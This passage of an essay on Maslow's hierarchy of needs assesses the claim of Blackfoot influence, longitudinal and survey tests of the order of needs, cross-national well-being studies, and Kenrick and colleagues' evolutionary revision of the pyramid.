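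Lawrence bases the case for influence largely on how Maslow's work changed. Maslow arrived studying dominance, and by 1942 he was publishing on security, self-esteem and motivation, which are also subjects of his Siksika manuscripts. This is suggestive, but Maslow had other reasons to change direction. He was learning from Benedict and Max Wertheimer in New York, and in December 1941 a parade he watched from his car moved him to work on a psychology that might help bring peace. Kenneth Feigenbaum and Rene Anne Smith argued in 2020 that Narcisse Blood and Ryan Heavy Head, who did much of the research on the visit, had overstated its influence. Lawrence objects that scholars who share their view rely almost entirely on non-Blackfoot sources. A fire at Red Crow Community College destroyed most of the primary material Blood and Heavy Head used, so the disagreement may be hard to resolve.

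Bear Chief and colleagues, two of whom are Blackfoot, deny that the hierarchy is Blackfoot knowledge. The elders they interviewed described a circle of relationships with the child at the centre, and said that children are born self-actualized, whereas Maslow thought few adults ever become so. Lawrence accepts that there are differences and thinks Maslow only partly understood what he saw. That may be true, but if every similarity counts as borrowing and every difference as misunderstanding, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that Maslow borrowed from the Blackfoot.

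Heavy Head's own claim is more limited and easier to support. He told Bear Chief and colleagues that the Siksika changed Maslow's idea of a fully developed human being by showing him a whole community with a kind of security he had thought was rare. The 1939 manuscript fits this well. If Maslow's impression of the Siksika was even roughly right, it also suggests that the pyramid's narrow top owes a good deal to his own society and may not reflect human nature. The case that he got the five needs or their order from the Siksika is weaker, because it depends on timing and resemblance.

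The elders also said that a community must meet all of a child's needs at the same time. This does not directly contradict Maslow, whose order describes what people want most rather than what children require. A very hungry child may think only about food and still need affection.

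## Tests of whether needs emerge in Maslow's order

Maslow's gratification claim is that once a person has largely satisfied one need, the next need in the order starts to matter more to them. To test this fairly, researchers have to follow the same people over time, measuring how well one need is satisfied and how important the next need is later. They must also compare people whose satisfaction rose with those whose satisfaction did not. Very few studies do all of this, and those that come closest have found little sign of the order.

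### What a fair test would show

Suppose Ana and Ben both have insecure jobs. Each rates, on a scale from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their security and how important security and friendship are to them. Ana then gets a permanent contract and Ben does not. A year later, they answer the same questions again.

| | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with security | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
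| Importance of security | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance of friendship | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Maslow would predict these answers. Ben's are as informative as Ana's, because if friendship had become just as important to him, the contract would probably not be the reason. We would look instead for something that happened to both of them, such as getting a year older. A real test would also need many more people, to rule out chance.

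Suppose a researcher meets Ana and Ben only once, after the contract, and asks them to rank the two needs by importance. Ana puts friendship first and Ben puts security first. Maslow's theory predicts this disagreement, so it is not refuted if people's rankings differ, or if friendship comes first on average in a sample with many people like Ana. But the rankings do not support the theory either, since Ana may always have cared more about friends than Ben does.

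Correlating how well people say their different needs are met on a single day is even less useful, because it ignores how important each need is to them. Suppose Ana is satisfied with both her security and her friendships, and Ben with neither. A secure job may have freed Ana to look for friends, but a friend may have found her the job, or she may be a cheerful person who rates everything highly. Maslow's claim is about what Ana wants next, and someone who has only just begun to want friends may not have any yet.

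### Categories and rankings

Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the early research in *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), which is still the best-known review. They covered ten factor analyses, three ranking studies, and a larger group of studies on the effects of deprivation and gratification.

Factor analysis identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If Maslow's five sets of needs are real divisions, answers about esteem should group together, separately from answers about love. Wahba and Bridwell found no consistent support for the five sets. Many questions belonged to more than one group, and the needs that overlapped were mostly not adjacent in Maslow's order. However, these findings are evidence about his categories, not about the order in which needs emerge. The questionnaires were also poor. Rauschenberger (1978) notes in *The Development and Test of a Markov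 Chain Model* that only one of the six that Wahba and Bridwell examined set out to cover all five needs.

The ranking studies did not produce a consistent order either. Wahba and Bridwell doubted that ranking was a suitable method because, as Ana and Ben illustrate, a person's ranking depends on which need currently dominates. Rauschenberger thinks the rankings could still be useful if researchers analysed them differently. Someone dominated by the need for love should rank love first, then one of its neighbours in the hierarchy (safety or esteem), and so on outwards. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five needs fit this pattern. A sample with many other rankings would therefore count against Maslow's theory. Researchers would still have to question the same people again to find out whether anyone moves from one need to the next.

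Schimmack (2023), in *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs: An Empirical Perspective*, calls asking people to rank the needs a straightforward test of the theory. When he asked 129 students in Toronto to rank the five needs, the average order matched Maslow's, with physiological needs first and self-actualization last. In another study he describes, 943 people recruited online put relationships first and the other four needs in Maslow's order.

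I do not think the students' ranking supports Maslow's theory of motivation. Most of them presumably had enough to eat, and Maslow held that a satisfied need no longer motivates, so they should not have put food first if they took "important" to mean "what I am most driven to pursue". They probably ranked needs by what they could least do without. Schimmack raises a similar problem for the online study, suggesting that people may have ranked food lower because they already had it. If people can read the question either way, we cannot learn much about prepotency from either ranking.

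The remaining studies in Wahba and Bridwell's review are more relevant. If deprivation makes a need dominant, people should give the most importance to whatever they are least satisfied with. One-off surveys found no clear evidence of this except for self-actualization. The few longitudinal studies of gratification did not support Maslow's theory, and the reviewers thought measurement problems undermined the limited support from one-off surveys.

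Many of the one-off surveys compared people in different jobs. *A Critical Review of the Application of Maslow's Motivation Theory in Industry* (Barling, 1977) reports that several found people in higher-status jobs cared more about self-expression and people in lower-status jobs cared more about security. In 1970, Gerrit Huizinga wrote a questionnaire around Maslow's own descriptions and found that lower needs mattered more to people in lower-level jobs, but higher needs did not matter more to people in higher-level ones. Even if both patterns had held, the reason could be that people who value security choose secure jobs, not that needs emerge in Maslow's order.

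### Following the same people over time

Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim published the first serious longitudinal test in 1968. They interviewed 49 young managers at AT&T every year for five years. According to *Evaluating the applicability of Maslow's theory of motivation in ancillary staff*, each interview lasted three hours, and the researchers rated the strength of each need from 1 to 3. They grouped the needs into safety, affiliation, achievement and esteem, and self-actualization, leaving out physiological needs.

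When a manager's satisfaction with one need rose during a year, the strength of the next need tended to rise too, but the correlations were low. Both changes covered the same year, so even a high correlation would not have shown which came first. Hall and Nougaim then divided the managers by their income in the fifth year, as a rough measure of success. The more successful managers ended up more satisfied, but achievement, esteem and self-actualization had become more important to both groups, which suggests that greater satisfaction did not cause the change. Hall and Nougaim concluded that the managers were probably moving through career stages, worrying about security early on and achievement later. Barling tested this explanation in South Africa and found no support for it.

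Edward Lawler and Lloyd Suttle criticised the AT&T study because it was small, relied on interviews that weren't designed to test Maslow's theory, and used raters who often disagreed (their agreement was typically between 0.55 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect). In 1972, they published their own study of 187 managers in two organisations, whom they questioned twice, six months or a year apart. This let them compare how satisfied a need was at the first date with how important other needs were at the second, which is close to the right test. They found little evidence of a hierarchy with several levels. They thought there might be two levels, with basic biological needs below all others, but their study of employed managers provided little evidence about people whose basic needs were unmet.

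The psychologist Clayton Alderfer proposed a simpler hierarchy with three needs: *existence* (food, pay and physical safety), *relatedness* (relationships with other people) and *growth*. His own results gave it little support. Using data collected on single occasions, he calculated 28 correlations between people's satisfaction with existence needs and their desire for relatedness. Nine were statistically significant, and all nine were negative, meaning that more satisfied people wanted relationships less. Alderfer also followed some groups over time and compared changes in their satisfaction with relationships to changes in their desire for growth. Two of these five correlations were significant and in the predicted direction. Both came from adults he followed for only a few days on a training course, so they are weak evidence for a theory of lifelong development.

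Rauschenberger used Alderfer's three needs in a much larger study, which he published with Neal Schmitt and John Hunter in 1980. He wrote to 3,850 recent high school graduates, and 547 completed all three of his questionnaires, which were ten months apart. They rated the importance of twelve features of the job they would like, such as good pay, trust between colleagues and the chance to learn new skills. For each pair of needs, Rauschenberger recorded whether the lower one was clearly stronger, the higher one was, or the two were about equal.

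Rauschenberger then analysed the movement between these states as a *Markov chain*, a model in which a person's chance of moving to another state depends only on their current state. If people were really moving, more should have changed state after twenty months than after ten, but this did not happen. He calculated that random error in the questionnaire could account for most of the apparent movement. His tables also show no upward drift from existence to growth, since 111 people shifted towards growth and 111 towards existence between the first and last questionnaires.

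Rauschenberger also argued against Maslow from the correlations between needs. If only one of *k* needs is strong at any time, and each is equally likely to be the strong one, the correlation between the strengths of any two needs is −1/(*k* − 1). That is −0.25 for five needs, or −0.33 for four, assuming hardly any of these young people were dominated by hunger. The actual correlations averaged +0.53 after he corrected for unreliable measurement, so people who cared more about one need also tended to care more about the others.

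Rauschenberger thought this severely disconfirmed Maslow's theory, but I think he overstated it. He himself suggested that people's mood on the day affected all their answers, which would raise the correlations whether or not Maslow was right. These young people also rated nearly everything as important. Their average scores for the three needs ranged from 13.4 to 14.5 out of 16, which left little room for a score to rise if a need became stronger.

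A bigger problem is that the study measured how important each need was to people, but not whether they felt it was met. If hardly anyone's pay or security improved much in twenty months, Maslow would not have expected much movement. Only 39 people began with existence needs clearly above growth needs, so few could make the shift from existence to growth that matters most to the theory. Participants were also rating jobs they hoped to have. The study is good evidence against the idea that young adults steadily move up the hierarchy as they get older, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone's circumstances improve.

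### What people have and what they want

Studies of whether people's needs are met have produced some more favourable results. In *Testing Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Hagerty (1999) compiled annual figures on all five levels for 88 countries from 1960 to 1994 and found that countries tended to make progress on them in Maslow's sequence. But he rejected the mechanism he had taken from the theory, in which a country must slow its growth in one area to grow faster in another.

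Hagerty's sequence may have little to do with motivation. A poor country may be able to feed its people long before it can afford to educate them all to a high level, even if they want both equally from the start. The order in which countries meet needs depends partly on cost and on what governments choose to fund.

Taormina and Gao (2013), in *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy*, obtained the result most favourable to Maslow among studies of individuals. They wrote new questions about how well each of the five needs was satisfied and surveyed 386 adults. As they had expected, satisfaction of each need predicted satisfaction of the one directly above it. This supports their questionnaire and suggests that neighbouring needs are related. But love could predict esteem because loved people come to respect themselves, or because people who respect themselves make friends more easily. People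 with strong family support and low anxiety also tended to report greater satisfaction of all five needs, so either factor could have raised all five together. Since Taormina and Gao measured satisfaction and not importance, they could not show that meeting one need makes people want the next.

A much larger study has the same problem. *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs* (Cramer and DeBlock, 2023) used data on 69,000 people in 48 countries and reported support for Maslow because measures linked to his levels predicted life satisfaction. Almost any theory on which health, money and friends are good for people would predict this, including theories that don't rank needs.

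Two studies from Mexico reached the opposite verdict. Rojas, Méndez and Watkins-Fassler (2023), in *The hierarchy of needs*, used a large representative survey to examine four assumptions that people commonly associate with Maslow:

- people satisfy their needs in sequence
- income is a relevant resource for satisfying them
- a need's place in the hierarchy corresponds to its contribution to well-being
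- Maslow's sequence is the best one to follow

They rejected all four assumptions. The result matters to anyone who would use the hierarchy to set priorities for a poor country, and it agrees with Tay and Diener's finding, reported by GoodTherapy, that the order in which people met their needs did not affect their well-being. It is weaker evidence against Maslow's theory of motivation, because even the assumption about sequence, which comes closest to something he said, concerns what people have rather than what they want. For example, a hungry child can have a loving family without having wanted love more than food.

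Méndez and Rojas (2024), in *Change in Maslow's hierarchy of basic needs*, analysed a 2014 survey of 38,560 Mexican adults. They chose fourteen questions to represent the five needs, but a factor analysis produced only four groups, because esteem and self-actualization merged. These two needs separated only when the researchers analysed the five questions about them on their own. Even then, one self-actualization question, about whether people's lives were close to their ideal, fitted poorly. This is another reason to doubt that the top two levels are distinct, at least in survey answers.

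Méndez and Rojas then used the five needs to explain differences in life satisfaction. Love and belonging came first, accounting for 28.7 per cent of the variation. Adding esteem explained another 6.5 points, physiological needs 1.8, safety 1.4 and self-actualization about 0.1. The last figure is misleading on its own because esteem and self-actualization were so closely correlated (0.68) that whichever entered the calculation first would account for most of what the two explain together. By itself, self-actualization accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation.

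The wording of the questions probably also made love look more important to life satisfaction. The survey asked people how satisfied they were with their life, and it measured love by asking how satisfied they were with their social, affective and family life. Someone who tends to give high marks would do so on all of these questions. The measure of physiological needs instead counted such things as missed meals, servings of fruit and household goods, including microwave ovens and digital televisions. But shared wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions about safety also asked how satisfied people were, and safety looked much less important than love. Relationships may well matter a great deal to Mexicans' satisfaction with life, but that wouldn't show that Maslow had the order wrong, because he ranked needs by how strongly people want each one when they lack it. As Méndez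 and Rojas mention, he thought that satisfying higher needs brought deeper happiness than satisfying lower ones.

They also found that 80 per cent of people scored high on esteem but only 18 per cent on physiological needs, roughly the reverse of Maslow's made-up figures for the average citizen. The two scales are hard to compare, since one measured how people felt about themselves and the other measured whether they owned goods such as a washing machine. Still, 22.5 per cent of the sample scored low on physiological needs and only 1.5 per cent scored low on love, so at least a fifth lacked material goods but not love. This counts against the view that people must obtain food and comfort before they can have close relationships.

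### Whether the tests missed Maslow's theory

A defender of Maslow can object, with some justification, that researchers have mostly tested the textbook version of his theory. In the model that Rauschenberger attributed to Maslow, nobody returns to a lower need, whereas Maslow said that danger can make safety urgent again. Rauschenberger's argument from negative correlations also assumes that people have one strong need at a time, but Maslow thought that most people have several partly satisfied needs.

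This defence does not rescue the theory, because Maslow's looser version still makes predictions. In his illustrative figures, most of a need emerges while satisfaction of the one before it rises from a quarter to three-quarters. If these figures are roughly right, people who go from serious deprivation to moderate satisfaction should change a lot, while people who were fairly satisfied to begin with should change much less, because the next need has mostly emerged already. Managers at AT&T were probably fairly satisfied as far as safety was concerned, so the longitudinal studies looked for the effect among people in whom Maslow would expect it to be small.

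A better test would follow people whose circumstances improve sharply, such as refugees who receive permission to stay or very poor families who start to receive regular payments. Ideally, a lottery would decide who received the help first, so that the people still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Before the change and several times over the following years, researchers would ask everyone what they wanted. They would also look at how people spent their time and money.

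Three results would count against the looser version. The first is that friendship and respect become no more important to the families who received help than to those still waiting. The second is that both become more important, but friendship does not tend to come before respect. The third is that relieving people's loneliness increases their desire for safety as much as making them safe increases their desire for company, which would mean that needs affect one another in no particular order. A single study might find one of these results because its measures were poor or it ended too soon, but several good studies with such results would be hard to reconcile with the looser version.

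Maslow also argued that most needs are unconscious and that early childhood can make people unusually tolerant of deprivation, and his defenders can use both claims to answer unfavourable results. Both may be true of some people. But defenders who use them to dismiss every unfavourable result need a way to detect an unconscious need or a protective childhood without first checking whether the person follows Maslow's order. Wahba and Bridwell concluded that the theory was almost untestable, and I think they were right if its defenders have no such method.

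## Need fulfilment and well-being across countries

Maslow could be wrong about the order in which people want things and still be right that everybody needs them. If everybody does, people who lack food, safety, love or respect should fare worse than people who have them, in both poor and rich countries. Several teams have tested this by surveying people around the world about whether they have these things and about their *subjective well-being*, which is how they rate their lives and how they feel, and then comparing the answers.

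The psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener published the best-known of these studies, *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, in 2011. They analysed answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries and found that, in every region, people who had met more of their needs tended to report higher well-being. The relationship is fairly loose, though, and a correlation with happiness may not be enough to show that something is a need.

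### Six needs in 123 countries

Tay and Diener used data from the Gallup World Poll, which covered 155 countries between 2005 and 2010, according to a University of Illinois summary of the study. They examined six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support and love, respect (including pride in one's activities), mastery, and autonomy. The first four resemble Maslow's lower needs, while mastery and autonomy replace self-actualization. Autonomy here roughly means feeling free to direct one's own life, a looser idea than Doyal and Gough's.

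The researchers scored each need as met or unmet, using a few yes-or-no questions. For food and shelter, they asked whether, at any time in the past twelve months, people had gone hungry, had too little money for food, or had too little money for shelter. Someone who answered no to all three had met the need. This measure is crude because a family that ran short of food once would give the same answer as one that was hungry all year.

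The three outcomes were *life evaluation*, positive feelings such as enjoyment, and negative feelings such as worry and sadness. To evaluate their lives, people imagined a ladder on which 0 was the worst possible life for them and 10 the best, and said which step they were on.

Together, the six needs explained 13 per cent of the variation in life evaluation, 23 per cent in positive feelings and 10 per cent in negative feelings. At 100 per cent, knowing which needs people had met would be enough to predict their answers exactly. Food and shelter mattered most for life evaluation, whereas social support and respect mattered most for positive feelings. A poor person with good friends may therefore enjoy most days but still rate their life poorly.

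Of the people who had met none of the six needs, 82 per cent put themselves on step 5 of the ladder or lower, compared with 32 per cent of those who had met all six. Both groups therefore included many exceptions, as 18 per cent of those with no needs met put themselves in the top half of the ladder and almost a third of those with all six met did not.

People also rated their lives more highly if they lived in a country where many others had met their needs, even after Tay and Diener controlled for how well each person's own needs were met. Perhaps a well-fed person is better off among well-fed neighbours, who are less likely to steal and more able to help. Another possible reason is that countries that feed their people tend to have better hospitals and courts.

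### Whether the lower needs must come first

Tay and Diener concluded that each need contributes to well-being largely independently of the others, so a hungry person gains from friendship and respect much as a well-fed person does. They tested whether the benefit of meeting one need depended on whether people had met the others, which statisticians call an interaction. The interactions explained at most 2 per cent more of the variation in well-being.

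This is probably true of most of the six needs, but 2 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that average ratings on the ladder were as follows:

| | Little autonomy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little food | 4 | 4 |
| Enough food | 5 | 6 |

In this example, autonomy raises ratings by one step for people who have enough food and not at all for people who do not. If the four groups were the same size and ratings had a standard deviation of two steps, the interaction would explain only about 1.6 per cent of the variation. So even when interactions explain little of the variation, one need could matter only when another is met, though this could hardly be true of every pair of needs.

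Some evidence supports this dependence. Macmillan's textbook figure *When Do Higher Needs Matter?* shows results from Martin and Hill's 2012 study of 77,000 people in the world's 51 poorest countries. Autonomy was associated with greater life satisfaction among people who had met their basic needs, but made little difference among those who had not. The two studies may not conflict, since Martin and Hill concentrated on countries where many people lack the basics. The figure's caption says that "Maslow was right", which goes too far, because a hungry woman might badly want freedom even if gaining it did not raise her life satisfaction.

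Tay and Diener also examined the order in which people meet their needs, using a method psychologists developed for analysing exams. Nearly every student who can answer the hard questions in an exam can also answer the easy ones. Likewise, if people met their needs strictly in Maslow's order, hardly anyone would have respect without also having food and shelter. For each need, the method produces a curve showing how likely people are to have met it at each level of overall fulfilment. If the order were strict, the curves would rise one after another and never cross.

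The researchers found only a weak tendency towards Maslow's order. Some of the curves crossed, so which of two needs people were more likely to have met could depend on how much they had overall. The order of the psychological needs was fairly similar across countries, but whether people had food and safety depended heavily on where they lived. This is unsurprising, because a drought or civil war can deprive a whole country of food or safety, while most people everywhere have some family and friends. Like the country-level tests of order, the analysis measures what people have, not what they want next.

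### How moods affect the answers

Tay and Diener's respondents answered all the questions in one interview, so the study cannot show that meeting a need makes people happier. Cheerful people may make friends more easily and get more respect. They may also notice respect more, since someone in a bad mood is likely to remember who was rude and forget who was polite.

The problem is worst for positive feelings. The survey asked people whether they had felt love and been treated with respect the day before, and whether they had enjoyed themselves that day. One good day would improve all of these answers. Feeling love is also arguably a positive feeling itself, so the researchers were partly using one pleasant feeling to predict another. This may be part of why needs explained more of the variation in positive feelings than in life evaluation, and why social support and respect seemed to matter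 so much. Mood is less likely to distort answers about hunger, because people usually know whether they have gone hungry.

Later surveys have asked better questions about needs but still have this problem. *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022) used data from 48,550 respondents to the European Social Survey in 27 countries, collected in 2012 and 2013. It tested self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence, and *relatedness*, or close connection with other people. Satisfaction of the three needs together had a correlation of 0.53 with happiness and 0.46 with life satisfaction, compared with only about 0.2 for household income. Income and perceived place in society had little further connection with happiness once the needs were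 taken into account.

Martela and colleagues' results do not establish that feeling competent matters far more than money. People report their income as a fact, but most of the questions about needs ask for impressions, which moods can affect as easily as they affect ratings of happiness. Some of the questions also overlap with the outcomes. One question about competence asked whether people felt a sense of accomplishment from what they did, and the researchers measured meaning in life by asking whether people felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. The two questions about autonomy were only weakly related, with a reliability of 0.36, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Income may also improve well-being partly by helping people meet their needs, as Martela and colleagues suggest, since money can buy time with friends and the freedom to leave a bad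 job.

Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock studied Maslow's levels of need using World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2020. They measured the first level by satisfaction with health, and the second by income and satisfaction with finances. For the third and fourth, they relied largely on how important people said family, friends, work and leisure were to them. These ratings may not show whether a need is met, since a lonely person may consider friends extremely important precisely because he has none. All the measures except income helped to predict individuals' life satisfaction. When the researchers compared whole countries, only satisfaction with finances did, so the country comparison gives weak support to Maslow's five-level theory.

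### Comparing one country with another

To compare needs across countries, researchers have to know that their questions work the same way everywhere. If a Peruvian and a Korean are equally satisfied with their friendships, but the Korean translation uses a stronger word for "close", the Korean will tend to score lower. Psychologists call a questionnaire *invariant* if people with the same level of satisfaction get the same scores regardless of their group.

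Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on the needs in self-determination theory. It measures the satisfaction and the frustration of each need separately, which gives six scores. In answers from 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages, the six-part structure held up everywhere, with "partial-to-strong" invariance. This means that people in very different countries understand the questions in much the same way. It doesn't show that the questionnaire measures needs, because a questionnaire about something people don't need, such as chess, could pass the same test. The respondents were also taking part in an international survey about sex, so they may not be typical of their countries.

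Comparisons of happiness have similar difficulties. Replication Index's *Subjective Well-being around the World*, a textbook chapter, reports that East Asians often choose the middle of a scale, while Latin Americans unusually often rate their lives 10 out of 10. Freedom, health and marriage strongly predict who gives a 9, but not who gives a 10, so some of the 10s probably reflect how people tend to answer surveys rather than an especially good life. Such habits are unlikely to explain the largest differences between countries. On the Gallup ladder, a country's average rating correlates at 0.81 with the logarithm of its median income.

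Richer countries do not score higher on every measure of well-being. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries about their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Excluding financial security, Indonesia had the highest average, 8.47 out of 10, and Japan the lowest, 5.93. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the averages as a ranking, because of translation and differences in how people use scales, and they do not claim that economic growth destroys meaning. Their sample includes no low-income countries, where the effects of going without food or medicine would be easiest to see.

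*Patterns of National Flourishing* (2026) used two waves of the same survey to sort the 22 countries into three groups, based on nine measures that included autonomy, competence and relatedness. Argentina, the Philippines and Indonesia did well, while Germany and Hong Kong did only moderately well. About 86 per cent of the countries stayed in the same group from one wave to the next, so the pattern is not just random noise, but consistent differences in how people answer surveys could also produce it.

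Researchers who use well-being to identify human needs therefore have to choose which kind of well-being to measure. Money seems close to a need based on how people rate their lives on the ladder, but people in middle-income countries seem to lack very little if the measure is whether they find their lives meaningful.

### Satisfied lives with little money

The people in these surveys mostly live in societies where they have to buy their food. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people in places where many people don't have to. The interviews took place at 19 sites on five continents, among farmers, fishers, herders and foragers, many of them Indigenous. Only 64 per cent of the households received any cash during the study period, and at most sites the researchers estimated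 incomes at less than $1,000 per person a year.

Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four sites averaged above 8. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2022, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 on the Gallup ladder. The comparison is inexact because Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, which tends to produce higher answers than the ladder. The difference averaged a full point in the latest surveys that allow a comparison. Subtracting that point leaves 5.8, which is still high for such low incomes, though the difference seems to be larger in poorer places.

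Wealthier households at these sites tended to be slightly more satisfied, but wealth alone explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. The Mongolian site in China's Ordos Desert had the most possessions per person, but average satisfaction there was only 5.3. People along the Juruá River in Brazil had about a twentieth as much and averaged 8.4.

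McGill University's *Surprising new evidence on happiness and wealth* (2024) quotes the study's senior author, Victoria Reyes-García, as saying the study proves that the wealth industrial economies generate "is not fundamentally required for humans to lead happy lives". The study supports that claim reasonably well, but it does not show that people can do without material things. The researchers estimated income from goods that people buy, such as motorbikes and cooking pots, and left out livestock and home-made canoes. They also cite an earlier study of 33 similar communities, where adults earned an average of $505 a year in cash but had $1,852 once the value of crops, animals and forest products was included. A family with little money may still eat well if it can grow food, keep animals and fish. In need theory, money is a satisfier, which people need only where they have no other way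 to get food and shelter.

Galbraith and colleagues did not test whether people's satisfaction varied with how much they ate or how healthy they were, so the study cannot show how satisfied hungry people were. They note that some of the communities struggle to meet basic needs, which they suggest may explain why some averages were as low as 5.1. The lowest average was among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, who had about $4 worth of purchased goods per person.

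The researchers also don't know why people at the other sites were so satisfied, but they suspect that family, spirituality and closeness to nature are important. Asking people may not settle this. In *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies where life satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, people who said they were satisfied often gave no detailed reason. When people did give reasons, health came up in all three societies.

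### Whether happiness shows what people need

Self-determination theorists define need more strictly than most of these surveys can test. For Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), a desire counts as a basic psychological need only if satisfying it is essential to well-being, not just helpful, and frustrating it makes people more likely to fare badly. A correlation between having something and being happy shows at most that it helps.

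In all 22 countries that VanderWeele and colleagues studied, people who attended religious services more than once a week reported higher average flourishing than people who never attended (7.67 against 6.86 overall), although the gap was negligible in India. Few people would conclude that everyone needs to attend services, since those who never go seem to manage fairly well. A need theorist would probably call services a satisfier, meaning one way of meeting a need such as company or meaning. That may be right, but the correlation would look much the same whether services were a need, a satisfier, or something that happier people are more likely to attend.

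People's values also make it harder to infer needs from life satisfaction. In *Alternative Recipes for Life Satisfaction*, Headey, Trommsdorff and Wagner question the common assumption that the same things are associated with life satisfaction everywhere, and examine how people's priorities affect it in five regions. If devout people are happier when they can worship and ambitious people when they succeed, both correlations are genuine but reflect what those people care about, whereas people need things such as food and sleep whether or not they care about them.

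The stricter test is also a problem for Tay and Diener's list. If rating one's life above 5 is enough for well-being, none of the six needs is essential to it, because 18 per cent of the people who lacked all six rated their lives above 5. The survey questions may be partly at fault, since someone who was robbed and short of food months before the interview may have been fine by then. Better questions would probably reduce the 18 per cent but are unlikely to eliminate it, because people can get used to a great deal and may come to want only what they can have.

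Suppose the soil around a remote village contains so little iodine that the children grow up deficient, which can permanently impair their mental development. They do not crave iodine, and because all their neighbours are in the same condition, nobody feels unlucky. They rate their lives 8 out of 10. A survey within the village would find no correlation between iodine and happiness, because nobody has enough, and a comparison with the anxious residents of a nearby city might suggest that iodine makes people unhappy. The villagers still need iodine, because without it they cannot learn or do many things they otherwise could have. A strict hedonist might reply that they have lost nothing that matters if they are just as happy as they would have been, but most people would give their own children iodine without first checking whether it would make them happier.

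The opposite case, in which lonely people say they are miserable, is easier to study with surveys. These people are badly off by almost any theory of well-being, so researchers don't have to look for unreported harm. It is still uncertain whether loneliness caused the misery, but researchers could find out by following people who lose or gain companions.

Autonomy is harder to establish as a need than iodine or companionship. If healthy people who have never made an important decision for themselves say they are content, no blood test will reveal a deficiency, and their survey answers are, if anything, evidence that they don't need more say over their lives.

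## The evolutionary revision of Maslow's list

Surveys of happiness are an unreliable way to find out what everyone needs, because people can be content without things they require. Evolutionary psychologists instead ask which motives helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) used this question to rebuild Maslow's hierarchy in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*. They kept most of his lower levels, removed self-actualization and put parenting at the top. They say they use "needs", "motives" and "goals" somewhat loosely, but they nearly always discuss needs as drives. They also say much of the proposal is speculation.

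### Three questions about a motive

Kenrick and colleagues think that Maslow often failed to separate three questions. The first is what a motive is for, meaning how it helped ancestors pass on their genes, through their own children or through relatives. The second is when the motive develops in a person's life, and the third is what triggers it at a particular moment. Their example is a mother nursing her baby, which has three explanations that are all correct: nursed infants were more likely to survive, pregnancy and childbirth changed her hormones, and the baby has just started to suck.

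Maslow's treatment of sexual desire shows why it helps to separate the questions of what a motive is for, when it develops, and how urgent it is. He grouped sexual desire with hunger at the bottom of the hierarchy, but it serves reproduction rather than survival and does not develop until adolescence. The order in which motives develop also differs from their order of urgency, which can change in a moment. Kenrick and colleagues imagine someone at lunch with the boss who finds a scorpion crawling up their leg and immediately stops caring about food or status. If it were only an ant, and the boss had just mentioned a promotion, the person could deal with it later.

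### The seven motives

From the bottom of the pyramid to the top, the revised list is:

1. immediate physiological needs, such as food and water
2. self-protection
3. affiliation
4. status or esteem
5. mate acquisition
6. mate retention
7. parenting

Maslow grouped friends, partners and children under love. Kenrick and colleagues separate them because people treat each differently. For example, parents expect to give their children far more than they get back, whereas a friendship that lopsided would probably end.

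The top three motives come from *life-history theory*, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, finding mates and raising young. Humans, like elephants, spend many years growing before they reproduce, and then invest heavily in a few offspring. People have to grow up before they can attract a mate, and normally have to attract a mate before they can raise a child.

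Kenrick and colleagues draw the levels as overlapping triangles because later motives join the earlier ones without replacing them. A salmon puts all its energy into a single burst of reproduction and then dies, but human parents must still eat, avoid danger and keep friends, partly so they can look after their children.

The revised pyramid orders motives mainly by when they develop, so the longitudinal studies that counted against Maslow do not count against it. Those studies followed adults, and Kenrick and colleagues think adults already have the full range of motives available. But this also means the revised pyramid gives little idea of what an adult will want next.

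### The argument against self-actualization

Kenrick and colleagues do not deny that people want to fulfil their potential, or that this matters to them. They deny that it is a separate evolved motive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A motive belongs on the list only if it did a distinct job in helping human ancestors to pass on their genes.
2. The drive to self-actualize either helped them to do so or is a by-product of other abilities, such as setting goals and imagining possible selves.
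3. If it is a by-product, it did no job of its own.
4. If it did help, it helped by winning people status and mates, which other motives on the list already cover.
5. Either way, it does not belong on the list.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. To support it, Kenrick and colleagues cite artists such as Pablo Picasso and Duke Ellington, whose talents brought them fame, money and romantic opportunities, and experiments in which men showed off their creativity more when they were thinking about mating. The premise is consistent with the fact that many people write poems without thinking about status or sex. Birds migrate when the days shorten without knowing that the journey will lead them to food, and human motives could work the same way.

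A better objection comes from the article's discussion of mastery. Kenrick and colleagues allow that a general drive to solve problems might have helped our ancestors find food, stay safe and make friends. They add that such a drive would appear very early in life and should be kept distinct from the drive for status. Much of what Maslow called self-actualization, such as a violinist's wish to play better, looks like an adult form of this problem-solving drive.

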